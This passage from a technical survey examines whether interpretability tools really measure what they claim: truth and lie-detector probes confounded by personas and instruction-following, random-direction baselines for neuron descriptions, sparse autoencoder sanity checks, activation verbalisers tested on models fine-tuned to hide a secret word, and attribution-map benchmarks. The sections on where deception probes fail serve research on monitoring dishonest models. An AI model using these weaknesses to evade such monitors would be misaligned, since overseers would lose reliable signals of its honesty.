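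The formula has no term for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the question can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, let h be 1 if the question has more than ten words and 0 otherwise, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. This probe minimizes the loss but detects only the length of the question.

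The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard unsupervised methods identified positive reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, when it was added. The two standard methods separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead, and CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

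When a sentence giving a fictional Alice's view of the review replaced the random word, the methods mostly followed Alice's view. A model trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern only when the prompt repeated her view several times. The results show that CCS can return whichever feature is most prominent, but on ordinary prompts that feature may well be the right one.

CCS resembles attention rollout, which has no term for the class. A researcher looking for the review's sentiment and another looking for Alice's opinion would run the same computation on these prompts. They would use labels only at the end, to decide which of the probe's two answers means "true".

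### What do lie detectors respond to?

Most current lie detectors do use labels, so they share the weakness in the truth and compliance example. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier designs on 8,916 answers from three models. Half the answers came from a normal assistant and half from a persona that denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate the two by recognising the persona's prompt alone, so the researchers also placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt.

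In a further test, truth conflicted with compliance. For instance, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct answer "(13)" above "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format. The table shows AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
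|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores far below 0.5 are more informative than scores near it, because they mean that the probes consistently ranked the compliant falsehood above the non-compliant truth, as the probe in the two-dimensional example did.

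The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include cases where the instruction demands a false answer, so they expected its perfect score in the last column. Its score on the personas is better evidence, because its training data included no personas. They still don't claim to have found every confounder. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on compliance and on two similar tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

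Whether some of the persona failures count as failures also depends on the question being asked. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant would say. For someone who wants to know what the persona believes, a probe that follows the persona is correct.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested whether probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions respond to lying or only to the instruction. The probes still separated the two instructions even when the inserted replies made no claim and so could not be lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes, more than the training data or the choice of layer did.

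Topic and style can cause the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests a probe meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. The test compares prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with real conversations from WildChat. Random directions stayed near chance, so an arbitrary direction is not enough to separate the two sources. But the sources also differ in topic and style, and a probe that responded only to those differences could pass this test.

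### How similar are the directions?

Probes for the same property can have very different directions, so cosine similarity can be a misleading way to compare them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes with five prompts. The probes trained with explicit instructions were similar to one another even though the instructions were worded differently, but most had low similarity to the probe trained without instructions.

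*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Two ways of averaging examples of the same concept produced directions with a cosine similarity of 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in another and −0.01 in a third. Directions found by optimisation were almost perpendicular to both, but had comparable effects on behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five ways of fitting probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. It interprets a cosine well below 1 as a sign of "genuinely different directions". The directions do differ geometrically, but the probes may still do the same job.

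*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) explains how this can happen. Its activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them, and differences between probes in the other dimensions barely affect their scores. It therefore weights the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

wₐᵀ Σ w_b / √(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ · w_bᵀ Σ w_b).

The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the activations on a dataset, equals the correlation between the probes' scores on that data. Suppose the activations have variance 100 in one dimension and 0.01 in another, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores correlate at 0.998. In the paper's experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well truth probes carried over to new kinds of data, compared with 56 per cent for the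 ordinary cosine.

The choice of test data matters as much as the measure. On the 100 answers in the earlier example, the scores of correct probes for truth and compliance would correlate at 0.8 because the labels do. On a balanced set with 25 answers of each kind, their correlation would be zero. The two faulty probes from the example would still correlate at 0.99 there, which shows that they respond to the same thing.

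## Would a random neuron or direction be explained just as well?

A probe starts from a property and looks for a direction that carries it, while a neuron description does the reverse, starting from a neuron or direction. Descriptions usually differ from one neuron to the next, so they would mostly pass a query swap. But if a random direction gets an equally convincing description, a convincing description isn't evidence that the model uses the neuron for the property described.

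### From top examples to a description

A unit here means any part of a model with a single activation per input, such as a neuron or a direction. To describe a unit, researchers run the model on many texts or pictures and sort them by how strongly the unit responds. A person or a language model then writes down what the inputs at the top of the list, called the top-activating examples, have in common. This procedure can be applied to any unit. The activation of a direction v is the dot product of v with the model's activation vector, so a random v has top-activating examples too.

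To score the description, a judge, usually another language model, uses it to predict how the unit responds to new inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. In simulation, the judge predicts the unit's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the judge picks out the texts that activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the unit.

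### Patterns in random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested whether neurons have clearer top examples than random directions. BERT is an early language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or randomly drawn sentences.

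| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were about equally strong for neurons and random directions. When annotators found one, it covered 6.8 of the ten sentences on average for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

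The samples are so small that the difference between 80 and 82 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so neurons could still have a moderate advantage. The sentences came from four collections, and their separate counts add up to the totals in the table. The totals therefore seem to count sets of sentences, each from one collection, and there may be fewer than 25 different neurons.

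The patterns also changed with the text collection. For neuron 221, the top examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card.

A simple example explains both results. Suppose sentence vectors have two dimensions and form four tight clusters, with songs around (3, 0), recipes around (0, 3), football around (−3, 0) and law around (0, −3). The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives songs an average score of 2.4 and recipes 1.8, so its top ten sentences are all about songs. In a collection without songs, the top ten are all about recipes. Almost any direction has a clear pattern in its top sentences, because they tend to be neighbours, and neighbours have similar meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence of such clustering in BERT. Neurons' top examples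 resembled their own nearest neighbours more closely when the neuron had a pattern than when it didn't.

Different neurons also shared some of their top examples. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted without the most unusual 10 per cent, so a few odd sentences aren't the main cause.

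BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided the sentences into five groups by each neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 0.8 per cent of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent in all four collections as activation rose. In one collection, five groups fall into a given order by chance once in 120 times, so chance can't easily explain the same order in all four. The researchers tested only neurons, however, and random directions might also pass. They recommend checking every description on more than one dataset.

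### Synthesised pictures

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a dataset. The usual technique, activation maximization, starts from noise or a blank image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats.

Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise to a person, so researchers add an image prior, which favours pictures with natural properties. A prior may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or restrict the search to pictures that a trained image generator can produce. Such constraints can make the pictures for different units look alike.

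Suppose two units respond to a two-pixel picture with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3). The pictures that maximise w · I − ½‖I‖² are the weights themselves, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If we also subtract (I₁ − I₂)², to favour smooth pictures, they become (2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2), with a similarity of 0.98. The units haven't changed, but the smoothness term suppresses the detail in which they differ. An image generator has a related effect, giving every unit, and even a random direction, a realistic picture, much as the saved masks and switches gave every neuron a recognisable picture in deconvolution. A realistic picture is therefore not evidence that a unit represents something natural.

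Even a picture clearly specific to one unit may be a poor guide to the unit's usual behaviour. If a unit responded with strength 5 to every dog and strength 10 to an odd texture that never appears in photographs, activation maximization would find the texture and miss the dogs.

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone could arrange this deliberately. They built "fooling circuits" into image classifiers to distinguish photographs from pictures that are still being synthesised. A manipulated unit responds normally to photographs but follows a different signal during synthesis, so feature visualization produces a picture chosen by the person who built the circuit. They also found that an unmodified classifier processes synthesised pictures differently from photographs through much of the network. They proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, we can learn almost nothing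 about its response to other inputs from knowing which input activates it most.

These results show a weakness that a query swap would not detect, because the pictures for two manipulated units can look completely different and both be wrong. It is better to test whether people who see a unit's picture can predict which photographs activate it.

### Does the score notice a wrong description?

A score meant to reject bad descriptions should fall when the description gets worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description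 and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron fires on pets. The description "animal" would score as well as "pet" on recall, even though it is too broad, and "dog" would score as well on precision, even though it is too narrow. A common check is to show people the top examples and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so it favours vague descriptions.

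Their two tests generalise the example. The missing-labels test takes the inputs that fit the correct description and removes a random half of them. The extra-labels test instead adds random inputs until the set is twice its original size. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones. The table shows how often the score fell for real units in vision and language models.

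| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation, half the sample from top examples | 88% | 60% |

Of 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve passed. The others failed mainly because many units rarely activate. Suppose a unit responds to 10 texts out of 100,000, and its description fits exactly those 10. If the description fit 10 more texts, accuracy would fall only from 1 to 0.9999, but IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5.

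Some well-known studies of language models used the kind of sample in the last row of the table. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 texts from the top of the unit's list and 25 at random. For the unit with ten activating texts, the random half would include one of the ten errors only about once in 400 samples. Correlation is a good measure on a representative sample, but the sample here would almost never include the evidence against the description.

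Heap and colleagues published a unit description that begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The unit's top examples all contain the word fragment "lat". The description fits these examples, but it would also fit the top examples of almost any other unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they used real broader categories instead of random changes to the labels. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. A score can change whenever the description does and still not show that the model uses the property described.

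### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe the units of a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where b is a constant vector. The encoder computes the numbers z from x, and most of them are zero. The decoder holds the directions d, usually many more than x has dimensions. Each z is called a latent, and it gets a description in the same way as a neuron. The hope is that training finds directions the model itself uses.

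Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether common measures can detect such learning. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions d keep their random starting values.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which texts activate a latent stay random, apart from a trained threshold.

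The table gives results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
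|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the description score, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents and then judged which of 100 texts activated it. Half of the texts did. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

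Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. One reason is that the paper's headline figures use whichever restricted version scored best on each measure. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, but neither version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure.

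The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because training can still move its vectors well toward particular features. A vector with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can turn u in any of these directions, so the vector can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given feature.

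Both versions with a restricted decoder have a trained encoder, and the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. The description score depends only on those texts, so the frozen encoder is the fairest comparison with the random directions in BERT. It did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7, although some of those had abstract descriptions. In this experiment, random activation patterns were clearly harder to describe than learned ones.

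An edit with no effect would get an editing score of 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes (0) and how often other facts stay the same (1). On another layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen version on Llama had zero explained variance and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. Similar editing scores on these models are therefore weak evidence that the autoencoders are equally good.

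Explained variance differed between trained and restricted versions at the usual level of significance in all 30 comparisons, probing results in 21, and editing results in 20. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't establish that the versions are equal.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the first three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent and the fourth 43 per cent, mostly the most common ones.

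*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that the measures are part of the problem. Repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder showed that two single-run probing scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained and frozen-decoder versions in the table differ by 0.029. A newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of five could detect a difference of 0.004. Chanin also trained similar autoencoders with different settings, and only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished the settings. Description scores were not among them. Repeating the frozen baselines with the larger test would help show whether training makes little difference or the earlier test was too noisy to detect it.

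Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well, so stronger claims about a feature require changing it and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

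### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders normally on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no latent could reliably respond to a particular word.

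On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, random weights scored noticeably lower. The latents of a very small autoencoder also received description scores similar to those of the standard one, even though the small autoencoder reconstructed the activations clearly worse.

The entropy of the tokens that activate a latent did separate trained from random models. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds only to "tasks", and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Trained models also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, whereas in random models a wider range of tokens usually meant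 a worse description.

This agrees with a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and random networks still have them because they usually give different tokens different activations. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a small model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

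So the descriptions from random models can be true. A latent described as responding to "tasks" may do exactly that. But the description isn't evidence that the model learned anything, and neither was finding parts of speech with probes in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues argue that an average description score can't show that autoencoders find more in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

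### Asking a second model to read the activation

Instead of using the top examples, newer methods insert an activation from the model under study into a second language model, the verbaliser, which describes it in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) also lets the user ask a question about the activation. The answer could come from what the first model computed, the text it was reading, or the verbaliser's own knowledge.

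Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these sources. In their task, the first model reads a text that mentions a subject such as the United States, and the verbaliser must name a related fact such as its currency. They compared two methods, LIT and Patchscopes, with a baseline that sees the original text but no activations. LIT uses a specially trained verbaliser and the activations of every token, while Patchscopes needs no such training and uses the activation of one token. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

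| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The verbaliser isn't given the text and has to get the subject from the activation, so its answers depend on the activation. But once it has the subject, it can supply the currency from its own knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show that the first model represented the currency.

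To check whether the activations contain enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from them, then asked an ordinary language model the same questions about the reconstruction. The language model scored 0.82 on currencies, against 0.79 for LIT, but 0.76 on the sports that athletes play, against 0.84 for LIT, so the reconstructed text may not explain all of LIT's success. They also gave the verbaliser knowledge that the first model lacked, and the verbaliser made up answers from that knowledge.

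*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this reconstruction into a method. Its system writes out the text it recovers from the activation, and a separate model then answers questions about that text. Users can inspect the recovered text before trusting the answer, but the answer still reflects the text more than anything the model under study concluded from it.

In a natural language autoencoder, a verbaliser that describes an activation in words is trained together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the description. The standard prompt, reproduced in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is the same for every activation, so any difference between two descriptions must come from the activations or from random variation in the writing.

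These descriptions can be very sensitive to the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev in which the description identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions, and Chalnev concluded that much of the success came from summarising the prompt. A copy of the prompt would probably also identify the right activation, but it wouldn't explain the activation.

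In a harder test, researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies verbalisers trained on the original models to twelve copies fine-tuned this way. The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of text positions. The verbalisers can't have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

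The verbaliser's stated confidence doesn't help to tell these cases apart. On the same kind of task, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that an oracle's written confidence number gave no useful signal. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was better calibrated, but the answers would also agree if a verbaliser always guessed the same word from the hints.

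Swapping the activation is a more direct check. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed and tests whether their ranking changes with the activation. The secret-word models would allow a stricter version. Researchers could give the "moon" model and the "snow" model the same text, with no hints about either word, and ask the verbaliser the same question about each. Only the activations would differ, so if the verbaliser reliably named the right word for each model, it would have to be getting that information from the activations.

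## When is an unchanged explanation correct, and a changed one wrong?

A query swap shows whether an output changed, but not whether it should have. When a photograph contains one dog, nearly identical maps for "terrier" and "poodle" can both be right, as in the earlier example. Similar maps can also be right when a photograph contains two different animals. If most of the sheep and goats in a model's training images were on hillsides, the model may use grass as evidence for both.

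### What supports a class, and what favours it over another

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". The same map can be correct for both "Why P?" and "Why Q?". But unless it is blank, it can't be correct for both "Why P, rather than Q?" and "Why Q, rather than P?", because swapping the classes must reverse every sign in the map.

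For a softmax classifier, "Why P?" has more than one answer. Suppose a picture has a bighorn sheep on the left and a bus on the right, and each half contributes to the two logits as follows.

| | Left half (sheep) | Right half (bus) |
|---|---|---|
| Bighorn | 3 | −1 |
| Bus | −1 | 3 |
| Bighorn, after adding 10 everywhere | 13 | 9 |
| Bus, after adding 10 everywhere | 9 | 13 |

Adding 10 to each entry raises both logits by 20, so the probabilities stay the same. The cosine similarity between the two maps rises from −0.6 to 0.94, but their contrast stays at 4 on the left and −4 on the right.

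In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built a pair of final layers like this for a real network, both giving the same predictions for every input. They placed a picture of a bighorn in a grid with pictures of other classes and measured how much of the positive relevance for "bighorn" fell on the bighorn picture. The share was 65.7 per cent with one layer and 11.9 per cent with the other.

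They then trained final layers with binary cross-entropy, keeping the rest of the network frozen. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises a shift in all the logits. The average grid score for relevance propagation rose from 52 to 92 per cent on one network and from 19 to 51 per cent on another. The two losses differ in other ways, so the shift may not explain the whole gain. Still, the explanation method was the same each time, so a map can seem to ignore the class because of the model's last layer.

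### Patches with known effects

With natural photographs, nobody knows which features a model uses for each class. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used the network itself to generate inputs for which they knew the relevant features. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in a small patch until it activated a chosen class, A.

In the double-feature test, the image has one patch for class A and another for class B, and removing either patch barely changes the other class's score. A correct explanation should move from A's patch to B's when the class being explained changes from A to B. In the single-feature test, the image has only A's patch, which barely affects B's score, so an explanation for B shouldn't highlight it.

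| Method | Double feature: overlap of the two maps | Single feature: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| IBA | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| FullGrad | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Lower is better in both columns. The overlap is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. The correlation compares how much more strongly the maps for A and B highlight the patch than its surroundings.

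Extremal perturbation looks for the smallest region that preserves a class's score, and IBA does something similar by adding noise to the network's hidden layers. Extremal perturbation did best when classes A and B both had a patch. When only A had one, it tended to highlight that patch for B as well. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that all methods that remove parts of the input may highlight the only predictive feature available, even if it predicts another class. Such a method would pass a query swap on a photograph of a cat and a dog by giving a different map for each class, but would give the same map for both classes on a photograph of the cat alone.

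Guided backpropagation's overlap of 0.56 looks surprisingly low, given that its maps correlate at nearly 1. Differences in brightness may be part of the reason, because unless the maps are rescaled first, an exact copy at half the brightness would have an overlap of only about 0.67.

"No effect" is only approximate, because these inputs are far from the network's training data and Khakzar and colleagues found the competing goals hard to balance. Since the single patch raises A but not B, a map of what favours B over A should mark it as strong evidence against B.

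In another experiment, two patches supported the same class, and either one alone produced the full score. Extremal perturbation usually highlighted only one of them. In a photograph of two similar dogs, it might therefore highlight one dog for "terrier" and the other for "poodle", even though the model used both dogs for both classes.

### Four pictures in a grid

Grid tests use real photographs. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) joined four ImageNet pictures of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. They measured the share of a class's positive attribution that fell on the picture of that class, so a uniform map would score 25 per cent. They made 2,000 maps per method, using only pictures the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

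The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did poorly when they traced the score all the way to the pixels. Positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right picture as inside it. Much of the error in integrated gradients was fine-grained noise. After heavy blurring, its maps for VGG11 located the right picture better than Grad-CAM did. Blurring also helped gradient × input on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues attributed the difference to ResNet-18's batch normalization layers, which recentre activations around zero.

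One objection is that networks never see such grids in training. Another is that the answer scored as correct can be wrong. One grid showed two breeds of dog. Each picture was easy to classify alone, but in the grid the second dog raised the logit for the first dog's breed. A map that marked both dogs would therefore have been accurate, but it would have lost points.

To remove this doubt, Rao and colleagues gave each picture its own classifier, with no connections to the other three pictures, in a test called DiFull. Any attribution to a disconnected picture is then definitely wrong. They also put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners. Only one could affect the score, but Grad-CAM highlighted both because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid.

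A high score on DiFull is less informative. Guided backpropagation located the right picture almost perfectly because no gradient can reach a picture that is disconnected from the class being explained. Its map moves from picture to picture as the class changes, but only because each class is connected to a different picture.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a longer study by the same researchers, added relevance propagation, with the z⁺ rule in most convolutional layers and the ε rule in the fully connected ones. This method did well on ordinary grids at every depth. But Sixt and colleagues found that, with a similar combination of rules, the fine detail within each region didn't depend on the upper layers. A grid test can't detect this because it measures only which picture receives the attribution.

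### Noise that follows the label

Suppose a program ignores the model and fills each map with random numbers, using the class name as the seed so that a given class always gets the same map. On a 224 × 224 pixel picture, the correlation between the maps for "cat" and "dog" would rarely be more than 0.01 away from zero, so the program would pass a query swap. A repeat run wouldn't reveal that the maps are noise either, because it would reproduce them exactly.

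The model-randomization test would detect a program that generates random maps from a seed unrelated to the model's weights. But the programmer could derive the seed from the weights, the picture and the class together. The maps would then change with all three and still explain nothing. So changing with the query is never enough to make an explanation correct, and a correct explanation needs to change only when the model uses different evidence for the two queries.

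Some trained explainers can behave a little like this program. They consist of one network that selects parts of the input and another that makes a prediction from the selection. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the first network could highlight the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another, so that the position alone would reveal the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed that training the two networks together allows this encoding, and proposed a test, EVAL-X, to detect it.

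EVAL-X can be gamed too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes "explanations" of film-review classifications built only from the model's predicted labels and word statistics. From ten tokens per review, EVAL-X recovered the label up to 83.7 per cent of the time, which was high enough for the explanations to avoid detection.

A harder case is *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022), which trains a second network, the explainer, to draw a separate mask for each class. The masks are sharp and differ greatly between classes. The explainer is trained on labels for the classes in each picture and on feedback from the classifier under study. Its masks could therefore reflect what the classifier uses, or the explainer could have learned to find the objects itself. Pictures that the classifier gets wrong would help to separate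 these possibilities. If the classifier calls a cat a dog because of the basket the cat is sitting in, a "dog" mask that reflects what the classifier uses should cover the basket.

### The same class in thirty networks

A difference between two maps can also come from randomness in training. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each network, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. The ResNet-18 copies had almost the same accuracy, between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent, but for some pictures their gradient maps highlighted areas that barely overlapped.

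For each method, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it. If this signal-to-noise ratio is s and the noise is independent between networks, two networks' maps for the same picture and class should have a cosine similarity of about s²/(1 + s²). The table shows the similarities this formula gives for their results for ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. SHAP, in the first row, estimates each pixel's average effect when different sets of other pixels are present.

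| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

A high ratio doesn't show that a method is good, since a program that always drew the same blob would have no noise. A low ratio doesn't show that the maps are wrong, since each may correctly describe its own network if equally accurate networks rely on different features. Whether the variation counts as noise depends on the purpose. Someone auditing one network needs to know its quirks, but someone studying which parts of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment doesn't, and could mistake a quirk for a medical finding.

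Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each setting and changed one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement between attributions the most. On images, it mattered less which source they changed.

Neither study compares maps for two classes, but their method suggests a baseline for doing so. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" differ no more than two networks' maps for "cat", we may learn little about cats and dogs in general from the difference. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps over many networks. Averaging over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, but the averaged map no longer explains any single network.

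### Subtracting two nearly equal maps

Contrastive relevance propagation and CASE both remove what the maps for different classes share. When the maps are nearly equal, this removes most of the signal but can leave the errors.

| | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map for A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct map for B | 58 | 31 | 11 |
| Correct difference | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Estimated map for A | 59 | 31 | 10 |
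| Estimated map for B | 59 | 30 | 11 |
| Estimated difference | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every estimate is within one point of the correct value, and the estimated maps look accurate. But once negative values are dropped and the rest are rescaled, the correct contrast marks only the head, while the estimated contrast marks only the body, both at full brightness.

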